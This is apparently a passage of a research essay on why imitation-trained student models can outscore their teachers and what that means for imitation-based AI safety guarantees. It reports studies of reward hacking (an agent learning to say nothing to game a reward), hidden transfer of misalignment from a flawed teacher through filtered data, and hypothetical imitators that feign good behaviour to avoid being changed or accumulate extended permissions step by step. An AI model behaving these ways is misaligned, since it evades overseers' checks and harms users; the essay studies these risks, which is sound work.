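| Small GPT-4-family model | Large GPT-4-family model | Correct labels | 10% to 80% of the possible gain | Nearly all | Latent capability | How much the supervisor's own knowledge added |

The gap is mostly real in the cases scored by an answer key, a test suite or chess games, although the clinicians' case is doubtful. When people or a language model judged the answers by reading them, the evidence shows only that they preferred the imitator's.

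### What each explanation predicts

A researcher can separate the explanations by changing one condition at a time. The table shows how each change should affect the student's lead if a single explanation accounts for all of it.

| Test | Exploited evaluator | Length and style | Denoising | Regularization | Latent capability | Outside information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score the same outputs with an answer key | Vanishes | Vanishes | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays |
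| Compare answers of equal length and format | Stays, unless length was the exploit | Vanishes | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Give the teacher a low temperature or a majority vote | Stays | Stays | Vanishes | Stays | Mostly stays | Stays |
| Test the student before imitation, with a few examples in the prompt | No lead yet | No lead yet | No lead yet | No lead yet | Much of it already there | No lead yet |
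| Train the student on true labels instead | Shrinks | Shrinks | Stays or grows | Shrinks; smoothed labels restore it | Stays or grows | Stays if the labels were the information |
| Use problems written after the training data | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays, unless the model was recalling solutions | Shrinks if test answers had leaked |
| List the teacher's mistakes that the student corrects | Few | Few | Scattered ones | Ones that break a simple pattern | Consistent ones too | Consistent ones too |

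### Same outputs, same conditions

Rescoring is the easiest test to run, because it needs no new training. A second language model is a poor substitute for an answer key, even if it comes from another developer. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' written answers to exam questions. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions, by 51% to 41%.

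The teacher should also get any advantages the student had in the test. Clinicians have no temperature setting to adjust, but averaging their ratings can also reduce noise. Doing this for Goldberg's 29 clinicians removed the formulas' advantage, as the denoising explanation predicts.

For models that reason before answering, a fair comparison also needs an equal token limit. *Masked Self-Distillation* (2026) compares a teacher and its students when stopped at the same point. At 4,000 tokens, one student had solved about 80% of the problems and the teacher fewer than 50%, and the student also led at all other limits up to 8,000. The opposite control is to make a model write more, which evidently does not by itself raise every model's score. *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026) reports that forcing a self-distilled Qwen3-8B to continue to 8,000 tokens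 nearly doubled the length of its answers but lowered its score from 29.2% to 28.5%.

### Changing the teacher or the labels

If a student benefits only from regularization, the choice of teacher should matter little. *Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning* (2026) describes such a case, in which a model learned several tasks in turn. Distillation raised its average score by 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, and changing the teacher made no difference. The paper concludes that the teacher only stabilized training.

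A study in particle physics found that students gained more from the strongest teacher than from the weakest. Colliding protons at the Large Hadron Collider produce sprays of particles called jets, and physicists need to pick out the few that come from top quarks. Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026), in *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, trained five small networks for this task with each of six teachers. They measured background rejection, which is 500 if a network wrongly accepts one in 500 of the other jets. The weakest teacher raised its students' rejection by an average of 9% and the strongest by 40%. Regularization that worked equally well with any teacher could explain a gain of at most 9%.

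These students also learned from the true labels, which could explain how all five outscored the weakest teacher. Researchers can test this by removing the labels, as *Distillation of Foundation Models for Time-dependent PDEs* (2026) does for networks that simulate fluids. A student trained only on data from its teacher, with no real data, still made smaller errors than the teacher.

A stricter test is to give the teacher a placebo, meaning random or empty information, in place of the solution. Any gain that remains with the placebo must come largely from what the student could already do. Robert and Qader (2026) recommend this test in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of methods in which a model is its own teacher. They report that even a random training signal can raise the scores of Qwen models, though not those of Llama or OLMo. Most of the on-policy distillation results described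 earlier come from Qwen students, so they need to be repeated with other model families.

Robert and Qader also ask for a comparison of older and newer benchmarks. Some models can complete half of the problem statements from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition from memory, but fail on benchmarks released after their training data ends.

### Which mistakes the student shares

Two systems with the same score can make entirely different mistakes. Error-overlap analysis sorts the test items by whether the teacher, the student, both or neither got them wrong. *Transferring Inductive Biases through Knowledge Distillation* (2020) used this analysis, drawn as overlapping circles, to show that a student's errors had become more like those of its teacher, a different type of network.

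Agarwal and colleagues provide the counts for such a table. They set every network to accept half of the true top-quark jets, so the networks differed only in how many of the roughly 200,000 background jets they wrongly accepted. The teacher is ParT, and the student, L-GATr-slim, is a tenth of its size. The bottom row is an estimate based on ParT's overall rejection rate.

| | Teacher wrong | Teacher right |
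|---|---|---|
| Student wrong | 370 (inherited) | 71 (new) |
| Student right | 140 (corrected) | 199,400 |

Only the corrected and new mistakes affect the gap between the student's score and its teacher's. The student corrects 140 of the teacher's mistakes and makes 71 new ones, so it makes 69 fewer overall.

The same network trained without a teacher shared 331 mistakes with ParT and made 145 of its own. It therefore already made about 34 fewer mistakes than ParT, and distillation roughly doubled that lead by removing 74 of the student's own mistakes and adding 39 of the teacher's. In all 30 pairings, distillation increased the number of mistakes the student shared with its teacher but removed a larger number of the student's own. When two teachers disagreed about a background jet, a student was more likely to accept it if its own teacher did, so it inherited that teacher's particular mistakes.

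A large overlap is not in itself evidence of copying. If ParT and the student made mistakes independently, they would share about one, but even the network trained without a teacher shared 331, presumably because some background jets look like top-quark jets to any network. Goel and colleagues build on a measure called error consistency, which corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

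k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of items on which both systems are right or both are wrong. For two systems with accuracies a₁ and a₂, chance agreement is c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂). By this measure, distillation raised the consistency between L-GATr-slim and ParT from about 0.67 to 0.78, and 0.67 is the right baseline for judging how much the student copied.

Numerical predictions allow a similar calculation. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) relates a student's true error to the teacher's error and to how the student departs from the teacher. With squared errors, the relation can be written as

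student's error = teacher's error + D − 2A

D is the average squared difference between the student's and the teacher's predictions. A is the average product of the unsquared difference (student minus teacher) and the correction the teacher needed (truth minus teacher). If the truth is 13 and the teacher predicts 10, the teacher's squared error is 9. A student that predicts 12 has D = 4 and A = 2 × 3 = 6, so its squared error is 9 + D − 2A = 9 + 4 − 12 = 1. A student that predicts 8 is just as far from the teacher but in the wrong direction, so its squared error is 25. The student beats its teacher only if A is more than half of D.

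### Scattered and consistent mistakes

The most informative evidence is which of the teacher's mistakes the student corrects. If the teacher is a model, researchers can ask it the same question many times and separate the mistakes it makes occasionally from those it makes nearly always. Denoising can correct only the occasional mistakes, so a student that also corrects the persistent ones must have drawn on latent capability, outside information or a useful restriction on what it could learn.

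A mistake may also be missing because the student has not learned it yet. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to end a list one item early in about 20% of their answers. After 42 steps of ordinary on-policy distillation, students that had almost never made this mistake still almost never made it. A variant that trains the student on tokens sampled from the teacher raised the error rate by 13 to 23 points in the same number of steps.

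The ordinary method changes a token's score in proportion to the probability the student already gives it, so the student learns an unfamiliar mistake very slowly. Some students acquired the mistake after longer training, while Qwen students that already made it in as few as 0.11% of answers picked it up within the 42 steps. The inherited mistake disappeared when Qwen3 students always wrote their most probable token, so researchers need to check sampled answers too.

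### A student that keeps its teacher's habits

Researchers can also compare how two systems work, whatever their scores. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) examines the steps that coding agents take to fix software, such as searching, editing and running tests. One of the agents, SWE-agent-LM-32B, was trained on recorded attempts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The student used every type of action its teacher used. The distance between their action distributions was 0.25, about half that between other pairs of agents. Both ran a test straight after creating a file far more often than agents in general. But the student concentrated its choices on fewer actions. Their entropy was 0.41 bits lower, equivalent to choosing among a quarter fewer equally likely actions. Some of that difference may come from the tasks, since the comparison used 284 attempts by the teacher and 498 by the student.

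This student's behaviour is more concentrated than its teacher's, as denoising would make it, but the student does not score higher. Lower entropy alone is therefore weak evidence that a student has improved on its teacher.

### When the best of many students is reported

Suppose a team trains ten students, each with the same 70% accuracy as the teacher, and tests all eleven models on 500 questions. Each model is equally likely to come first, so the best student beats the teacher in 10 of 11 such experiments, ignoring ties. On average, the best student scores about 3 points higher than the teacher.

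The team can correct for this by requiring a larger lead. The table shows how large the lead must be to keep the risk of a false claim at 5%.

| Comparison | Lead required |
|---|---|
| One student, chosen before the test | 4.8 points |
| Best of ten, Dunnett's correction | 7.1 points |
| Best of ten, Bonferroni correction | 7.5 points |

Without a correction, the best of these ten equal students would pass the 4.8-point threshold about a quarter of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of students. Dunnett's test is slightly less strict because it accounts for all the students being compared with the same teacher, whose score, if low by chance, makes every student look better at once.

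Students trained in similar ways also tend to be lucky on the same questions, so picking the best of them gains less. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, consider a company that privately tests 27 versions of a model, as Meta did before one release. The lead needed to count as more than luck is the same as for 5 to 19 independent tries, depending on how similar the versions are. Outsiders rarely know how many versions were tested or how many independent tries they amount to. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how companies could test several versions on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best.

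A simpler remedy is for the team to pick its best student on half of the questions and report that student's score on the other half. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) used such splits in *SOTA or Luck?* to check a statistical correction for leaderboards. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.4 points to 0.7. They estimate that the top score on SWE-bench Verified, 79.2% at the time, was 0.9 points too high. The record rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

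A student's score also depends on luck in training, which testing on new questions does not remove. In *Projected Distillation* (2026), three students trained by the same method from different random starts scored 74.9%, 31.1% and 68.8% on a mathematics benchmark. Sampling new answers from one finished student typically changed its score by only about 0.6 points. Anyone who claims that a method beats the teacher should therefore report the average of several training runs. Small tests add more noise. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between repeated evaluations of the same model, partly because one question on a 30-question test is worth 3 points.

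### The tests applied to the self-distilled code models

Qwen3-30B-Instruct is a good example because Zhang and colleagues at Apple ran several of these tests on it. Their imitator scored 12.9 points higher than the model it was trained to imitate.

Test suites determined the score, so style and a fooled judge are unlikely explanations for the lead, and it is too large to be chance. The 8.5-point gain on the older set of problems is the safer estimate, because the team tuned its settings on the newer set.

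Tuning the teacher's temperature removes only about one point of the student's lead, and on hard problems the student stayed 13.3 points ahead of the best-tuned teacher. A majority vote would be harder to arrange because two correct programs rarely match word for word, so researchers would have to run the programs on the same inputs and group them by their outputs. The team reported neither such a vote nor a comparison at equal numbers of tokens.

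The student started as a copy of the teacher, so its scores can be compared with what the original model achieves when given more attempts. With five attempts, the original model solved 53.5% of the problems, close to the 55.3% that the student solved with one. Much of the gain could therefore come from reliably solving problems that the original model solved only occasionally. But with five attempts the student solved 71.6%, including problems that the original model had missed in all five. Giving the original model a hundred attempts would show whether it can solve those problems too, but only rarely.

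Training on near-gibberish, which served somewhat like a placebo, still produced 5.7 of the 12.9 points, which supports the latent capability explanation. Researchers would need to compare the models at equal token counts to rule out longer reasoning, and test them on problems written after July 2025, when the Qwen model appeared, to rule out recalled solutions.

### Where the labels blur

Denoising is an effect and regularization is a pressure that can produce it, so both words may describe the same change. When a low temperature makes an imitator always give the demonstrator's usual answer, this is denoising if the demonstrator's other answers were slips. But the low temperature also imposes a simpler rule, one answer per question, even if the demonstrator had a good reason for each of the others. Asking the demonstrator again in exactly the same situation helps to show whether those other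 answers were slips, as it would with Goldberg's clinicians.

Training can also act much like a change in temperature. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) found that repeated self-training made a model steadily more confident while its accuracy barely changed. Researchers can check for this by scoring the student's and teacher's most probable answers. If the student's lead disappears, training mainly changed how the model spreads its probability. If the lead remains, training changed which answer the model ranks first.

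Even a perfect set of tests may not show how much of a gap each cause explains. Suppose a model scores 60%. Lowering its temperature raises that to 66%, training it on filtered answers raises it to 68%, and doing both raises it to 69%. Lowering the temperature adds 6 points on its own but only 1 point after the filtering, because the two changes remove many of the same errors. Any split of the 9 points between the two causes would be arbitrary, even though the four scores describe the result completely.

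## What each explanation does to safety guarantees based on imitation

Some proposals for safe AI rely on *imitation guarantees*, claims that a system is safe because it behaves, or was trained to behave, like a trusted demonstrator. Such a claim can mean that the imitator is no more capable than the demonstrator, that it rarely does what the demonstrator would not do, or that it shares the demonstrator's aims. A higher score can refute one of these guarantees without refuting the others.

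### Capability, behaviour and aims

The capability guarantee applies the ceiling argument to dangerous skills. If people do not know how to do something harmful, a model that imitates them cannot do it either. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) applies this reasoning to a model that writes a story about an AI taking over the world. The people it imitates cannot write a plan that would work in reality, so its story will not contain one.

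In *GPTs are predictors not imitators*, Yudkowsky objects that predicting a mistake differs from making it. An actress has to work out which mistakes the person she plays would make, but doing this correctly doesn't make her equally error-prone. Commenters agreed that training on prediction keeps rewarding ability beyond the human level, but some disputed Yudkowsky's further claim that a GPT's task is harder than being human. One replied that the difficulty depends on how accurate the predictions must be, since predicting well enough to function as a typical person is much easier than predicting almost perfectly. The training objective therefore doesn't cap ability at the human level, but this doesn't show that any particular model has exceeded it.

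Arbital's *Against mimicry*, a post from AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's blog, gives the best-known statement of the behaviour guarantee: a copycat "never does anything you wouldn't do". It won't plan to take over the world unless its user would. Christiano finds the guarantee attractively simple but thinks it fails when exact copying is impossible.

In his example, a person stacks some blocks in 3 seconds in 95% of attempts and knocks them over in the other 5%. A robot can knock them over just as the person does, but it takes 10 seconds to stack them. If the robot always knocks them over, its total variation distance from the person is 0.95. If it always stacks them, the distance is 1, because the person never stacks them that slowly. The robot that always fails is therefore the closer copy, even though the one that always stacks the blocks outscores the person by 100% to 95%.

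Cohen and Hutter defend the aims guarantee by arguing that very few people would accept human extinction, even if they gained total control, so a system that gained control and allowed extinction would be a very poor imitation of a person. *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, by contrast, argues that a flexible model trained on human decisions should learn something like the process that produced them, including planning. The model might then plan more effectively than people do, and by different means.

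Cohen and Hutter reply that the training data contain much human behaviour that is plainly not optimal. A model that acted like a person in most situations and like a perfect planner in a few would be a needlessly complicated explanation of those data. They also consider an imitator containing a planner with its own aims, which behaves well in training only to avoid being changed. Such a planner would do nothing for accuracy except approve the imitation, so they expect training to repurpose that part of the network for something more useful. They concede that this last argument is not conclusive.

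### What a score gap proves about behaviour

Cohen and Hutter's case depends on an advanced imitator being hard to distinguish from a person. A reliable difference in score is one way to distinguish two systems. Since their total variation distance limits the gap between their scores, a gap also sets a minimum on that distance. To see why, let p_S and p_T be the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to each output, and let every score s lie between 0 and 1. Then

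score gap = Σ (p_S − p_T) · s

Outputs that the student produces less often than the teacher cannot raise this sum. Each other output adds at most p_S − p_T, because s is at most 1. The gap is therefore at most the sum of p_S − p_T over the outputs that the student produces more often, which is the total variation distance.

The self-distilled code model gained 12.9 points. If that figure is accurate, the distance between the student's distribution and the evaluated teacher's is at least 0.129, averaged over the problems. Someone who sees one program and guesses that the student wrote it whenever it passes the tests will be right about 56% of the time.

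This holds whether or not the gain is real, because the derivation works for any evaluator that scores both systems between 0 and 1. Equal scores do not show that two systems behave alike, since systems with no outputs in common can still score the same.

A limit on total variation distance gives little protection against rare disasters. If a demonstrator does something harmful once in a million runs, an imitator at a distance of 0.129 could do it in almost 13% of runs. The score gap does not show that the student actually does this.

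The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is stricter about rare events:

KL(imitator ‖ demonstrator) = Σ p_imitator · log(p_imitator / p_demonstrator)

The divergence is infinite if the imitator ever does something the demonstrator never does. A small divergence is less reassuring about things the demonstrator rarely does. If the demonstrator does something in one in a million runs, a divergence of 0.1 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms) still allows the imitator to do it in about 1.2% of runs, and a divergence of 1 nat allows about 9.5%.

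Ordinary imitation training minimizes KL(demonstrator ‖ imitator), but the safety-relevant divergence is KL(imitator ‖ demonstrator). If a person never deletes a certain file and an imitator deletes it once in a thousand runs, the imitator's training loss is only 0.001 nats above the minimum, while the safety-relevant divergence is infinite.

### Likely steps that make an unlikely plan

Lowering the temperature can raise an imitator's score, and at every step the imitator still does something the demonstrator often does. Over many steps, these actions can add up to behaviour the demonstrator almost never shows.

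Suppose a manager receives 20 requests to extend a software agent's permissions and approves each one independently with 50% probability. The manager would approve all 20 in only about one in a million runs (0.5²⁰). But if approval is even slightly more probable than refusal, an imitator at a temperature near zero approves all 20 in every run. Each approval looks normal on its own, but the agent ends up with permissions that the manager would almost never have granted in full.

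The example assumes that the manager does not keep track of earlier approvals. If the manager became reluctant after ten approvals, refusal would become the more probable choice, and a good imitator would refuse too. An improbable sequence is dangerous when its steps have a combined effect that the usual mixture of choices would prevent. Improbability alone does not make a sequence dangerous, since any particular 500-word essay is improbable.

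The *quantilizer*, proposed by the researcher Jessica Taylor, limits this effect by working with whole plans. It starts from a base distribution, such as the plans a person might carry out, weighted by how likely the person is to choose them. It ranks the plans by estimated usefulness and picks at random from the top fraction q. No plan becomes more than 1/q times as probable as before:

p_quantilizer(plan) ≤ p_base(plan) / q

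The same limit applies to expected harm. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains that a quantilizer that chooses from the top 10% has an expected harm at most ten times that of its base distribution. MIRI is an AI safety organisation where Taylor worked.

The table applies several methods to a plan with 20 steps, each of which the demonstrator takes half the time.

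| Method | Highest possible probability of the plan |
|---|---|
| Exact copy | About 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Best of 16 complete plans | About 1 in 65,000 |
| Quantilizer over complete plans, q = 0.1 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Quantilizer at each step, q = 0.1 | 100% |
| Most probable choice at each step | 100% |

Limiting the increase in probability at each step is not enough because the factors multiply across steps. A cut-off that keeps the top 80% of probability raises a token's probability by a factor of at most 1.25, but over 500 tokens the combined factor can exceed 10⁴⁸. MIRI likewise warns in its announcement that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

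The guarantee also depends on the base distribution. *when to use quantilization* assumes that people may forget to mention some possible failures when they specify a goal, but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves. If the base distribution is a learned imitator, the factor applies to the imitator's probabilities. If the imitator wrongly gives a disaster a probability of one in a thousand, the quantilizer could cause it once in a hundred runs, even if the person would never do so.

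### An imitator that asks for help

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) presents an imitator with a formal guarantee on its behaviour. The imitator keeps a list of possible models of the demonstrator and updates their weights as it observes more actions. At each step, it gives each action the lowest probability that any of the highest-weighted models gives it. The remaining probability is the chance that it asks the demonstrator to act instead.

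Suppose one model gives actions A and B probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, while another gives each 0.5. The imitator takes A with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.3, and asks for help the remaining 20% of the time. As long as the true model stays under consideration, the imitator never takes an action on its own more often than the demonstrator would.

In a toy example, the imitator recommended restaurants to three clients who would quit if the recommendations clearly failed to match their tastes. It began with about half a million possible models of the human travel agent. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client quit. More than half of the steps needed no recommendation.

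The proof requires four conditions:

- The true demonstrator is among the models that the imitator considers.
- The setting α, which controls how many models it takes seriously, is well below the weight that the true model had at the start.
- The world responds to an action in the same way whoever takes it.
- The demonstrator remains available to answer questions.

If α is a thousandth of the true model's starting weight, the true model stays under consideration throughout with probability at least 99.9%. The imitator then asks for help less often over time, and its choices converge on the demonstrator's. An event that is extremely unlikely under the demonstrator stays unlikely under the imitator.

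This last bound is very weak numerically, however. With two possible actions, ten steps, a starting weight of 0.5 on the true model and α = 0.05, it rules nothing out unless the demonstrator's probability of causing the event is below about 10⁻¹⁹⁹. One reason is that the demonstrator also acts when asked, which adds to an action's total probability. In the example above, if the second model is the true one, action A has a total probability of 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6, or 1.2 times the demonstrator's. Over 20 such steps, the factor could reach 38. But if the demonstrator would never cause an event, the imitator never does either while the true model remains under consideration.

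Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge that any computer model of a real person is unlikely to be exactly right, so the first condition will often fail. Their guarantee also leaves little room for a higher score, because an imitator that converges on its demonstrator will eventually score the same.

### Optimizing close to a learned imitator

Developers often train a language model to imitate people and then use reinforcement learning to raise its score, with a KL penalty for moving away from the imitator. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model can stay close to the imitator without staying close to the people.

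The argument concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of its data and gives simpler ones more weight. One such explanation is "this person acts normally until a certain kind of event happens for the first time, and then does whatever maximizes the reward". Past data can't rule this out if the event has never happened. If the extra clause takes 20 bits to describe, the imitator must give this explanation at least 2⁻²⁰ of the weight of the normal one. An optimizer can then adopt the abnormal behaviour for a total penalty of at most 20 bits, or about 14 nats, however much data the imitator has learned from. More data help only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, which happens extremely slowly.

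The researchers tested part of this with Mixtral, an open language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a conversation, with Mixtral as the student, and rewarded the agent when the student's replies sounded positive. Mixtral's predictions of what the teacher would say served as the imitator. With a total KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, because the student then said nothing too and an empty reply earned a neutral score. GPT-3.5 Turbo judged the original model's teaching better in 88.7% of comparisons.

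A budget of 10 nats is enough to make behaviour that occurs once in 22,000 conversations occur every time. With that budget, the agent still sent many empty messages. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing, so the agent's behaviour probably differed more from people's than from that of the model trained to imitate them. The experiment did not test the theory's claim that the best-scoring behaviour tends to be simple.

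They also proved that a limit on total variation distance would be worse, even if the distance were measured from a perfect copy. Under that limit, only the actions that maximize the reward become more probable, and those are the ones to worry about if the reward is flawed. They recommend measuring the KL divergence from the cautious imitator that asks for help, because it never overestimates the probability that the demonstrator would take an action. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version of that imitator.

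### Traits that the score does not show

The most direct evidence on the aims guarantee comes from *subliminal learning*, in which a student picks up a teacher's traits from data that seem unrelated to them. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told a version of GPT-4.1 nano to prefer owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They kept only the properly formatted sequences and fine-tuned another copy of the model on them. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

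Harmful traits passed from teacher to student in the same way. The researchers took a GPT-4.1 teacher that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code and had it solve grade-school mathematics problems. They then removed every wrong answer and every solution with signs of misalignment. A student trained on the remaining solutions gave misaligned answers to about 8% of neutral questions, compared with less than 1% for students of normal teachers. Some of its answers recommended murder. Filtering with an answer key did not remove the teacher's other dispositions.

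A benchmark would not have revealed the animal preferences either. Accuracy on the MMLU exam questions fell by only 4 points after training on numbers and 2 points after training on code.

Cloud and colleagues proved that this can happen in any neural network if the student and teacher start from the same parameters. Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, and training the teacher to prefer owls raised both by 1. If the model's output on number sequences is 2a + b, that training raised the output by 3. A student that starts from the original values and learns to match the new output will raise a and b in the ratio 2 to 1. This also moves it towards the owl preference, although it was trained only on numbers. A student with different starting parameters might match the numbers through changes unrelated to owls.

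Later studies disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices instead of the whole model. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the prompt. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt. The original model's rate was 8.9%.

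Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found the effect after training all the parameters of a small model. They also found it, though usually much weaker, between models with different starting parameters, training data and designs. When student and teacher were the same Pythia model, 97% of training runs produced a stronger preference than any control run, with a median increase of 35 percentage points among those runs. When the two had different starting parameters and saw their training data in a different order, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer from an OLMo teacher to a Qwen student for any of three animals.

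The effect also appears in on-policy distillation. Tang and colleagues screened the training text for references to the animal, and the preference still passed to the student. The strength of the teacher's preference did not fully predict how much would transfer. Teachers trained on first-person statements had a stronger preference than those trained on third-person statements but passed on less of it.

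Abilities can pass between models this way too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher learned an arbitrary mathematical function from 50,000 examples. A student trained only on the teacher's word continuations and ordinary answers could partly predict the function. Its R² was 0.38, compared with 0.92 for the teacher and 0.27 for a simple linear formula. The effect was substantial only when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its sampled words.

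These results support the idea that a student can inherit its teacher's dispositions as well as its answers, which is reassuring only if the teacher has no hidden flaws. They provide little evidence about imitating human demonstrators, who share no starting parameters with a model. Cloud and colleagues recommend that safety evaluations examine where a model and its training data came from, as well as how the model behaves.

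### How each explanation affects the guarantees

The table shows what happens to each guarantee if a single explanation accounts for the student's higher score.

| Explanation | No more capable | Rarely does what the demonstrator would not do | Shares the demonstrator's aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited evaluator | Holds, as far as the score shows | Weakens by at least the size of the gap | Weakens if developers selected for the score |
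| Length and style | Holds, as far as the score shows | Holds for form, may fail for content | Unaffected |
| Denoising | Fails, most clearly on long tasks | Holds for single steps, can fail for long plans | Mostly holds for a single demonstrator |
| Regularization | Weakens | Can fail in unusual cases | Weakens if exceptions express the aims |
| Latent capability | Fails | Holds only near the training examples | Not established |
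| Outside information | Fails | Depends on the method | Depends on the source of the information |

If the student scored higher by fooling the evaluator, its score is no evidence that it is more capable than the demonstrator, and it may be less capable. But the student must produce some outputs more often than the demonstrator does, or it would not have scored higher. If developers repeatedly kept the version that scored best, they also selected for pleasing the evaluator, which the demonstrator may never have aimed to do.

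An imitator's style can hide a failure of the behaviour guarantee. The LLaMA models trained to imitate ChatGPT closely matched its tone and layout but made false claims that ChatGPT would not have made. Readers who trusted ChatGPT's answers had no visible reason to trust the imitators' answers less.

With denoising, the imitator takes only steps that the demonstrator usually takes, but it can finish long tasks that the demonstrator almost never completes without a mistake. Where human error normally stops a harmful project, the imitator removes that protection. It can also be less cautious than the demonstrator, because the demonstrator's occasional refusals disappear when the imitator samples at a temperature near zero.

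Imitating a group adds another problem, because the imitator can approve a plan that no member would approve in full. Suppose one person approves the first and second parts of a plan, another approves the first and third, and another approves the second and third. If the imitator gets each part in a separate conversation and follows the majority, it approves all three. A vote also makes errors permanent if most of the group share them, as with the chess models.

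Regularization tends to remove exceptions. A doctor might follow a special rule for one patient in a thousand. A student that ignores the rule loses at most 0.1 points on its average score, and a gain of 1 point on ordinary patients more than offsets that loss. If the rule prevents a fatal reaction, the student is more dangerous than the doctor despite its higher score.

If latent capability explains the gain, the limit on the model's performance depends on what it learned before imitation training, not on the demonstrator. Weak or harmless demonstrations therefore do not show that the model is weak or harmless. Equal scores do not show that the model is only as capable as the demonstrator, because a strong model may be imitating human errors well. Demonstrations of correct answers do not establish the model's aims, since systems with many different aims could learn to give the same answers.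 In situations unlike the demonstrations, the earlier training may determine what the model does.

When the student benefits from outside information, the safety guarantee depends on how that information is used. Keeping only the correct 60% of a teacher's answers makes any remaining answer at most 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67 times as probable, the same kind of limit a quantilizer provides. On a problem the teacher solves 1% of the time, the factor can be 100. The limit holds for the filtered data, but it holds for the student only if the student reproduces those data exactly. Reward extrapolation has no such limit over a whole answer, because it can multiply the probability of a rare token by a large factor at every step.

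Outside information can also introduce aims the demonstrator did not have. A student rewarded for passing tests learns whatever passes them, including tricks the test writers overlooked. But the students that learned misalignment from correct mathematics show that filtering for correct answers does not remove a flawed teacher's aims.
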